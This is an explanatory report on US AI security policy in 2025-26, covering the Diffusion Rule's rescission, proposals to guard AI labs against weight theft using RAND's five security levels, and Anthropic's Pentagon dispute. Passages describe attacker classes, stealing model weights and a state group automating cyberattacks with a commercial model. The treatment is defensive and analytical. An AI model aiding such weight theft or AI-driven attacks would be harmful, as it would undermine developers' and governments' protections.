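On May 13, 2025, two days before the main compliance date, Commerce announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. Commerce called the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive". But an agency normally has to issue a new regulation to remove an old one, and BIS did not issue one for another 18 months.

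Lawyers had to advise clients on a rule that was still in the regulations but not being enforced. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* noted that the regulations had not changed, but concluded that the entry for weights had "effectively been removed". Felice Laird, a former Commerce official, was more cautious. Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025) reports that she told a government advisory committee in June 2025 that she would advise companies to follow the rules as published, and called for a decision on whether to fix them.

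The uncertainty also affected older controls. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. The Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to a different section of the regulations, and Holland & Knight (2026) report that BIS received questions about whether it still applied. Although the administration had never meant to relax the requirement, Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that BIS did not confirm it still applied until May 2026.

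In the same month, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce had to send to Congress before it could take effect. Commerce had argued that the press release was only the first step towards a new regulation. GAO accepted this for the planned rescission, but not for the decision to stop enforcement, which was already final.

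Commerce had not sent it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. GAO cannot force an agency to act, so little changed in practice, but the opinion left companies with some legal risk. The government has five years to bring a case under the export control statute, and a later administration might take a different view of exports made in the meantime. Companies could argue that they had relied on the press release.

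The eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* shows that the regulations still referred to weights under entry 4E091 on August 7, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded the regulations behind the Diffusion Rule on November 19, after the control on weights had been law for 22 months.

### Powers that needed no new statute

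The Biden administration needed no new statute to collect information from developers, test models with their consent or restrict the export of weights. None of these measures allowed it to stop an American company from training a model or releasing it in the United States. The reporting duty came closest to regulatory oversight, but it had the weakest legal basis because a new president could end it by signing an order. Linklaters (2026), a law firm, says the same is true of Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary testing. A later order could also remove its ban on mandatory preclearance, so future presidents could tighten control as well as loosen it.

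A regulation offered more legal protection. Removing the Diffusion Rule took a formal process and a year and a half, but a press release was enough to suspend it in practice. Congress could make such a control harder to abolish by writing it into a statute, but officials would still have to be willing to enforce it.

Voluntary testing lasted longest, probably because it required little of the companies and gave them access to government expertise. Its weakness is that developers can decline to take part, and they have more reason to decline if they have more to hide.

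The control on weights was still in the regulations when Commerce acted against Anthropic in June 2026, but it would have been little use because it exempted remote access and foreign staff. Commerce relied on other provisions. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce appeared to treat the model itself as the controlled technology for the first time.

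## 2024 and 2025: the case for guarding AI labs like weapons programmes

While the Biden administration collected reports and tested models by agreement, several writers outside government wanted AI labs protected on the scale of a weapons programme. They had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals people at all mental tasks, and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all of them. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

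1. Such AI will soon be decisive for national power.
2. AI labs cannot keep its secrets from a hostile state, above all China.
3. Only the government can secure those secrets.
4. Good security takes years to build, so the government must step in before the critical models exist.

Someone can believe that Chinese spies are stealing from the labs and still doubt that federal officials should run the labs.

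### The main versions

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) sets out a plan for making advanced AI safer and more secure. The State Department commissioned the plan from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises federal agencies, and received an early version in February 2024. According to VentureBeat, the work took more than a year and drew on conversations with over 200 people, including lab executives and security officials. The department did not endorse the plan, and told The Washington Times (2024) that it was one of many sources officials might consult. In June 2024 Gladstone AI (2024) urged Congress to explore rules for private companies on licensing, legal liability and whistleblower protection, which would fall far short of a government project.

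The project idea reached a wide audience the same month, when Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay series. OpenAI had recently fired him, allegedly for leaking information, after he wrote an internal memo criticising its security. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the government would take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He presented this mainly as a forecast. He expected officials to be late and clumsy, but he trusted them more than he trusted the heads of start-ups.

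On November 19, 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that it fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. MeriTalk reports that this was the first of 32 recommendations. The commission stressed winning a race, whereas Aschenbrenner had put more weight on theft. Axios (2025) interviewed two commissioners the following February and found a broad appetite in both parties for outcompeting China but little for regulating AI companies, a mood that suited a spending programme better than Gladstone's licences.

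Gladstone's founders then moved closer to Aschenbrenner's position. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), they spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, former intelligence officers and former special forces soldiers, and toured a data centre with some of them. They wanted to know how a national project could work and how it might fail. They blacked out many passages before publishing.

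### How the forecasts have fared

The first premise depends on Aschenbrenner's expectation that labs would build systems that could do AI research themselves. A hundred million copies might make a decade's progress in a year, which he called an intelligence explosion. Even a few months' lead might then decide a war. If a spy stole the weights of such a system at the right moment, the spy's country could start the same process, and the American lead would disappear.

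In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) replied that the case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Several dates in that argument have since passed.

| Forecast | Source | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI beats people with doctorates at raw problem-solving | Aschenbrenner | 2025–26 | Met |
| AI brings in over $100 billion a year | Aschenbrenner | 2025–26 | Met, at annualised rates |
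| Washington debates a Manhattan Project for AGI | Aschenbrenner | 2026–27 | Met early, in November 2024 |
| AI agents can do most software engineering | Lab staff, in Harris and Harris | About April 2026 | Missed on a strict reading |
| Key AGI breakthroughs leak to China | Aschenbrenner | June 2026 at the latest | Undecided, since a successful theft may never come to light |
| A government AGI project is under way | Aschenbrenner | 2027–28 | Not yet due |
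| Superintelligence exists | Aschenbrenner | 2030 | Not yet due |

*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 tally on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year by July. The software forecast is harder to score. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of the changes.

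Aschenbrenner's forecasts about what AI could do have held up well, and Kannegieter's doubts about the pace look weaker than they did in 2024. But the first premise is about national power, and none of the forecasts that have come true so far concerns the military balance. The nearest evidence is the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in December 2026. A state that alone found such weaknesses would gain a real advantage in espionage, but that is far short of Aschenbrenner's prediction that superintelligence would make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s.

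### Whether the labs leak

Aschenbrenner wanted to protect model weights, which he thought would matter most once AGI existed, and training methods, which he called algorithmic secrets and thought needed protection immediately. He estimated that better methods improved computing efficiency by half an order of magnitude a year, or about threefold. Four years of progress at that rate would be worth a hundredfold increase in computing power. By comparison, he guessed that American chip controls perhaps tripled Chinese labs' computing costs.

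He had seen little protection for these methods. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets and that the labs did almost no background checks. Federal prosecutors had recently charged a Google engineer with stealing AI code. Gladstone's investigators told The Washington Times that some researchers worked on their laptops in coffee shops, and that a lab security official was not worried about Chinese theft because no comparable Chinese model had appeared. Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not comment.

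Harris and Harris went further in 2025, writing that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab. Insiders they had interviewed for their earlier work said foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. They conceded that most labs had since improved their security somewhat.

Much of this evidence comes from anonymous sources, and outsiders cannot check it. The public cases, such as the Google prosecution and the theft of a Microsoft cryptographic key by Chinese state hackers, show that China steals from American technology companies, but not that it has the weights of every leading model.

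The performance of Chinese models also doesn't prove whether anyone has stolen from American labs. The lab official was wrong to conclude from the absence of a matching model that nobody had, but a matching model could also be built without theft. R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests. OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on o1's answers, which requires no break-in. Harris and Harris themselves regard Chinese labs as serious contenders even without espionage. By late 2026 the best Chinese models with published weights were some months behind the American leaders, which either theft or good engineering could explain. If the explanation is mostly engineering, perfect security would gain the United States less time than Aschenbrenner hoped.

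Two incidents in 2026 slightly strengthen the case. In October, eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* reported that Cathedral, a security start-up, had entered some of Anthropic's internal systems and, by its own account, reached salary records and staff messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking Anthropic's rules for reporting security flaws, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards. The same month, according to TechSpot, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reached its model weights.

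The Anthropic intrusion shows that a small company could get into part of a leading lab in 2026. It is weak evidence about the security of model weights, which Cathedral did not obtain. It is more relevant to algorithmic secrets, because a few messages between researchers can be enough to reveal one.

### RAND's five security levels

Calling a lab "secure" or "insecure" means little without specifying the attacker. In 2024 a team at RAND, a research organisation, defined five levels of protection for model weights according to the kind of attacker each should stop.

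| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobby hackers, and scattershot attacks by more advanced groups |
| SL2 | Professionals who take opportunities as they find them |
| SL3 | Cybercrime gangs, terrorist groups and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable states' cyber agencies, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The same agencies, when the theft is a top priority |

The boundary between SL3 and SL4 is less clear in practice. Intelligence officials told Harris and Harris that states often train or support criminal groups, so a defence against such groups may need some of the measures meant to stop states.

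The labs' published plans were far below the top of this scale. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any lab, placed itself at the bottom of its own similar scale. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Google DeepMind later planned to reach SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Nevo adds that OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely.

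An expert who works with the labs told Harris and Harris that the next generation of models might already need SL4. Reaching it would take at least a year and a half to two years and a "massive investment". A lab that started in April 2025 would finish between October 2026 and April 2027 at the earliest.

SL5 would almost certainly require new buildings. The developer would have to keep the weights on a completely isolated network, disable most communication at the hardware level, inspect devices rigorously and verify key components. It would also have to defend against side-channel attacks, in which a spy infers secrets from signals a machine gives off, such as its power use. The components would have to come from the United States or from suppliers that defence officials trust for highly classified work, but many parts in current data centres come from China. A former officer of Mossad,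 the Israeli intelligence agency, told Harris and Harris that even security experts underestimate how hard this would be.

Nevo says in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that SL5 would not force a whole company into a sealed building, because most staff never need to read the full weights. But he also says that nobody has a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet while preventing attackers from extracting its weights. CSET's warning about untrusted users concerns the same difficulty. A developer could therefore have SL5 protection for a model it keeps to itself long before it could offer the same protection for a model it sells to millions of people.

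Nevo wrote his plan for the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. He wants the government to prepare SL5 as an option without requiring anyone to use it yet. The work falls into five areas:

- **Software.** The NSA would help companies audit their code, and the Pentagon's research agency would develop ways to replace insecure parts and prove that programs behave as intended.
- **Hardware.** Agencies would share tamper-resistant technology, trace where components come from and perhaps stockpile the most important ones.
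- **People.** Agencies would help companies screen staff, limit their access to weights and protect them from threats.
- **Buildings.** After a feasibility study, the government would build small secure sites that run finished models but do not train them, and then full-scale ones.
- **Testing and intelligence.** Government teams would attack important AI systems every three months to find weaknesses, and spy agencies would warn companies about threats.

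The small sites could also house a model in an emergency if it turned out, after training, to need protection. The full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with companies, as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories.

This plan is easier to defend than Aschenbrenner's because it does not depend on predicting when superintelligence will arrive. It also slows nobody down while the tools are unused. But somebody would have to decide when to use them, and companies would have the most to lose from new restrictions when their models were most valuable.

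### What only a government can do

Aschenbrenner argued that companies could not secure their labs alone, because only the government can subject staff to intense vetting, threaten them with prison for leaking and draw on the NSA's knowledge of how states attack. He cited an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably steal AGI weights even after an all-out private effort to protect them, if it made the theft its first priority. The expert also thought that cutting the chance of theft below 10 percent would take something close to a government project. Aschenbrenner gave no calculation behind this figure, so it is only one person's judgement.

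The government's own record of keeping secrets is mixed. Aschenbrenner lists the theft of 22 million security clearance files from federal systems among successful acts of espionage. Edward Snowden took a large store of secrets from the NSA, and AI Frontiers reports that the agency then required two people to approve sensitive actions. Some private firms keep secrets well. Aschenbrenner cites quantitative trading firms, whose staff could give away their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation but evidently do not.

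A company may fail to stop a foreign intelligence service because it lacks the means or because it sees no profit in using them. Nevo stresses the second problem. A developer bears only part of the damage if someone steals or tampers with its model, and it falls behind if it spends heavily on security while its rivals do not. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company's leaders understood the danger but expected a light penalty at most. The researcher called this a guess. If it is right, heavier penalties would help even if the government never ran a lab. Federal agencies would still have to supply what companies cannot get, such as secret intelligence about attackers.

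Security also slows research. Aschenbrenner accepted that strict measures might slow a lab by 10 percent, putting it at a disadvantage if its competitors did not adopt them. If every American lab slowed down equally, he argued, the country would keep 90 percent of its progress as a lead over China rather than none. This assumes that everything leaks without the measures and nothing leaks with them. If spies take only some of the secrets, or Chinese researchers find the same methods themselves, the measures still slow research by 10 percent but protect less of the lead.

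### The dangers of a crash programme

Even some people who accept that superintelligence may be near object to the conclusion that the government must act early. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that a bid for AI dominance would provoke rivals. If the United States gets close to superintelligence, China has a reason to sabotage the project before it is finished, by cyberattack or even by striking data centres, because the United States might use the system to dominate China or lose control of it and endanger everyone. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it could be stable if states manage it carefully.

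Everyone whom Harris and Harris consulted agreed that China would notice the power consumption of a project this size, even if it were secret. They also found that a cheap attack could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months or more. They argue that private labs will provoke China even without the project as they approach superintelligence, so the United States might as well be ready. But they also want the project to disrupt Chinese AI work from its first day, which would increase the chance of the reaction that Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

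A purely defensive programme would be less provocative. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want states to keep the weights of the most advanced models away from terrorists and small pariah states. They also recommend some openness about data centres, so that rivals can judge what is happening inside. SL5 would make that harder to judge, because a site that no foreign agency can penetrate gives rivals less reassurance.

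Other critics worry about who would control the result. Aschenbrenner thought it reckless to leave a weapon-like technology with chief executives, and trusted that the courts, Congress and the military's habit of refusing illegal orders would restrain the government. Harris and Harris are less confident. They warn that a political appointee who happened to oversee the project might end up with more power than any leader in history, and that secrecy would keep the controlling group small. They propose that several people approve major decisions, that researchers report directly to overseers, and that these checks be in place before they are needed. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) also starts from the possibility that the government centralises the work, and proposes seven features to make that less dangerous.

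A closed project might also lose the people it needs. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would sooner join a start-up than move to rural North Dakota. By one measure, nearly half of the best AI researchers come from China, and many might fail security vetting. Harris and Harris expect many researchers to put up with isolation because they see the work as a calling. Nevo's point that SL5 would restrict only small groups is more reassuring, at least for a programme limited to protecting weights. Moving all the research to a guarded site, as Aschenbrenner and Gladstone propose, would affect far more people.

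### Ownership, partnership or mandatory standards

People use "nationalisation" and "Manhattan Project" for several arrangements that differ in who owns the models and who pays. In the earlier example of a company whose model finds software flaws, the government could buy the company, bring it into a secured joint project, or leave it private and make it meet security standards.

**Full ownership** would remove the main legal obstacle to secrecy, because officials could classify a model that belonged to the government. A lab researcher urged Gladstone to recommend nationalisation while it was preparing its 2024 plan. By 2026 prominent people were discussing the idea openly, though often for reasons unrelated to espionage. Futurism reported that in March OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had long thought it might be better if building AGI were a government project. Alex Karp, head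 of the defence software company Palantir, warned other executives that nationalisation was coming.

The proposals that followed were mostly about money and public accountability. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would take half the stock of the largest AI firms as a one-time tax. A public fund would hold the shares, with votes, board seats and dividends. Three days after Sanders announced it, President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, objected that nationalisation would fuse corporate and state power and could lead to Chinese-style social control. In August, Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argued that publicly owned models could serve democratic values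 instead of profit. (This Sanders is the data scientist Nathan Sanders.)

None of these plans would by itself make a model harder to steal. A government that held shares in the software-flaw company could vote on its directors and collect dividends while the weights stayed on the same servers. A minority stake also probably would not give officials enough control to classify the model.

Aschenbrenner expected **a secured public-private project**, which he compared to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He thought the labs might "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. Harris and Harris suggest that the Energy Department supervise such a project, because it has experience with supercomputers, secure sites and nuclear non-proliferation. Most of the specialists they interviewed did not think the government could run the work day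 to day. Cost is another reason to keep companies involved. The largest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. Under the Harris and Harris plan, private investors would keep paying for more capable models and share in the profits, while the government paid for security, oversight and research on controlling AI.

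The software-flaw company would become something like a defence contractor, with some classified work and staff cleared to do it. It might still sell a version of the model once officials judged it safe to release, much as Boeing used its work on bombers to build airliners.

**Mandatory security standards** would change the least. The company would keep its model, customers and staff, but would have to satisfy inspectors. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND (2025) compared seven American systems of this kind. These protect chemical plants, nuclear reactors, the electricity grid, medical records, payment card data, classified information held by contractors, and other sensitive defence information.

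Self-certification worked badly in healthcare and defence. When health officials began auditing a sample of the organisations that hold medical records, they found that many lacked basic safeguards. Defence contractors vouched for their own cybersecurity until auditors checked a sample in 2019 and found problems such as missing multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The Pentagon now requires independent assessments of many contractors.

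Weak legal powers and staff shortages also hampered oversight. For years the electricity industry's own body ran a voluntary scheme that some companies did not fully follow. In 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout, Congress gave the body the power to impose penalties. The number of medical privacy investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, while complaints rose. The law behind the chemical plant rules expired in 2023, so nobody can now enforce them.

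Security rules can give detailed instructions or set only a goal, such as keeping intruders away from dangerous chemicals. Detailed instructions are easy to check but encourage companies to meet the requirements without asking whether their sites are secure. Goals suit varied sites better, but the regulator needs experts who can judge each company's plan. AI security changes quickly, which favours setting goals, but few people outside the intelligence agencies can judge a defence against a foreign state.

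Mitch and colleagues outline four approaches for AI. In the strictest, Congress would create an institute in the Commerce Department to register high-risk models, approve security plans, inspect sites, try to break in, and fine or suspend developers that fell short. They rate this approach highest for security and likely compliance, but expect it to burden industry the most. In a milder approach, federal agencies would use models only from developers that met certain standards, so a company could avoid the rules by giving up government business. The other two are certification by an industry body and purely voluntary cooperation.

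These ratings are judgements about design. The RAND team had too little public data on actual security to say which of the seven existing systems protects best, and it interviewed few current lab employees. The comparison supports firmer conclusions about verification, because auditors in both health care and defence found failures that the organisations had not reported.

Congress could combine standards with a secured project. It could require every frontier developer to meet SL3 soon, since that level is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, while the government builds a few SL5 sites for models that later need them. Companies would then have less to change in an emergency, and most AI research could stay where it is.

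## February to August 2026: the Pentagon dispute and classified testing before release

At the start of 2026, the Trump administration was trying to reduce AI regulation. The law firm Ropes & Gray recounts that Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, told federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, and proposed a single national standard in March 2026. By August, federal officials were examining the leading developers' models before release.

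Classified testing before release came about mainly because officials worried that Mythos, an Anthropic model, could be used in cyberattacks. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon earlier in the year was about something else, but it showed other companies that refusing the government could hurt them.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic already worked within the government's security system when the dispute began. American intelligence and defence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

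National security agencies used a version of Claude called Claude Gov. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, the use of weapons that attack people without human control). These limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce them.

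In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise of lawful use would be a weak safeguard. He objected to autonomous weapons because Claude was not reliable enough for a task where a mistake could kill people. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

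Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from federal work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Biden had used that Act with AI developers only to collect information. District Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the two threats were inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

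Amodei refused on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

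*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, stresses the uncertainty that commanders face when the supplier of an essential system reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, which Judge Lin agreed it was free to do, but it does not explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for its civilian customers.

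### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth based the designation on two procurement statutes. As Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, the company had to bring a separate challenge for each. The courts ruled opposite ways in the two cases.

| | Military procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
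| Early ruling | March 26: suspended the designation | April 8: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation lawful, by 2–1 |
| Further steps | Government appealed the March ruling | October 13: Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

Judge Lin found the government's evidence weak. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. The memorandum relied mainly on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. Government lawyers later retreated from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their remaining argument was that officials could not trust a company that criticised them in the press.

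Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Hegseth had violated the procurement statute. Officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban and told it "we are very close here", which she thought was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

The D.C. Circuit case depended on whether a company can be a supply chain risk without hostile intent. The 2018 Act covers the risk that somebody will sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its operation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association, explains that the majority read these verbs neutrally, taking "manipulate" to mean arrange or control skilfully and "deny" to mean decline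 to allow. The majority therefore considered what Anthropic might do, regardless of its reasons. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Katsas's conclusion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to prevent uses the Pentagon considered authorised.

Judge Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop people who subvert systems by deception. She warned that under the majority's broader reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable would immediately count as a risk. Software companies routinely sell under licences that restrict use, so the majority's rule gives the Pentagon a strong bargaining position against many of them.

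Anthropic similarly argues in its petition for rehearing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. The full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

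Meanwhile the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its own systems and barring it from defence work. This is narrower than what Hegseth announced in February. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers in the California case accepted that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Other agencies kept using it, reportedly including the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon and is said to have respected both of Anthropic's restrictions.

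A supply chain designation controls what the government buys, so Anthropic could still train any model and sell it to the public. But the dispute showed that a facility clearance and a good record as a supplier did not protect a company that refused an official demand.

### Mythos and the May testing agreements

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release because of its cyber abilities, although no agency had ordered it to. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems.

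*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, traces this kind of release to 2019, when OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages, partly for fear that people would use it for disinformation. Some observers regarded the handling of Mythos as a publicity stunt, but a company can sincerely worry about a model and also profit from its reputation for danger.

Attackers can still use other models when the strongest one is withheld. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that attacked about 30 targets in late 2025. The group automated most of the work with a commercially available model and custom software that directed the model.

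The government's civilian testing programme grew at about the same time. On May 5, the Commerce Department's testing centre reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk reports that the centre had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The centre was therefore testing Anthropic's models by agreement while another part of the government was removing them as a security risk.

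The new agreements cover tests before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may supply versions with some or all safeguards removed. These versions are useful because testers learn little from a model that refuses dangerous requests about what it could do for someone who gets past the refusals.

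### The May draft

White House officials were also preparing an executive order that would give security agencies a larger role. PPC Land describes a draft that would have let the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, study advanced models for 90 days before release. Companies that already tested with CAISI might have faced a separate, classified process. Participation would have been voluntary. Most accounts describe the period as "up to" 90 days, though SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the draft asked for at least 90.

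Trump postponed the order on May 21, a few hours before he was due to sign it and while some of the invited executives were on their way to Washington. He said that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Fortune, 2026). Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks reportedly opposed the draft, while OpenAI reportedly supported it. Musk's company xAI had signed its testing agreement 16 days earlier, so opposing this order did not necessarily mean opposing government tests.

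Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that technology companies broadly supported testing. One unsettled question was whether a company that had lent a model to the American government could also share it with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

A longer review gives testers more time to find dangerous abilities and gives defenders more time to repair the software a model can break. But a three-month wait could use up much of a developer's lead over its Chinese competitors. RUSI asks whether the 30 days that Trump later accepted were the minimum for a proper cyber review or "simply the period that proved negotiable", and no published evidence shows which.

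### The order of June 2

Trump signed a revised order on June 2, without a ceremony. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a sequence that the software-flaw company could follow:

1. Treasury, the NSA and CISA have 60 days to develop classified benchmarks, meaning standard tests, of models' cyber abilities, and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
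2. The company asks the government whether its model, which may still be under development, qualifies. The NSA director decides after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. If the model qualifies, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days. The terms must protect confidentiality and intellectual property and guard against misuse by insiders.
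4. The company and the government together choose "trusted partners" that will receive the model early, to promote secure innovation and strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that should get help with AI-based defence.
5. The company releases the model to everyone else when it chooses.

The 30-day period comes before the model's release to the trusted partners, though many press accounts describe it as a month's review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model to themselves. A bank chosen as a partner could repair its systems before other banks had access to the model.

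Trump's threshold depends only on cyber ability, so it is narrower than the definition in Biden's order. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify, although CAISI could still test it by agreement.

Biden's 2024 memorandum had already called for classified NSA tests but kept a civilian institute as the companies' main contact. Trump's order gives Commerce, acting through NIST, only a consulting role. Ropes & Gray regards the choice of an intelligence agency as significant and warns that foreign developers may hesitate to hand their models to American intelligence.

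Section 3(c) provides that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The order also creates no penalty for refusing a test and no power to stop a release after a bad result. But its general provisions preserve agencies' powers under other laws, including the export law that Commerce used against Anthropic ten days later.

The White House said, in a post quoted by Fortune, that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", because such overreach would chill free speech and innovation. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order "a step in the right direction" but worried that it was vague. Ropes & Gray expects pressure from the market as well as from officials. If most large developers take part, a company that stays out may look careless to customers and investors.

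RUSI adds that giving the government early access can help a company win federal contracts, and doubts that a company the government has just labelled a supply chain risk can comfortably refuse a voluntary request. Anthropic could legally have declined a test in June, but it was already in court over its previous refusal.

### The national security memorandum

Three days after the June 2 order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which replaced Biden's memorandum. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) contains the public text. NSPM-11 concerns the AI that military and intelligence agencies buy and use, whereas the order concerns models that companies plan to release.

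NSPM-11 turned the Pentagon's position in the Anthropic dispute into general policy. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block the use of an AI system their missions depend on, degrade it, or materially change it without approval. As far as the law allows, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. Agencies also have 120 days to revise their buying procedures so they can quickly adopt models from several suppliers, which would make it easier to drop any one of them.

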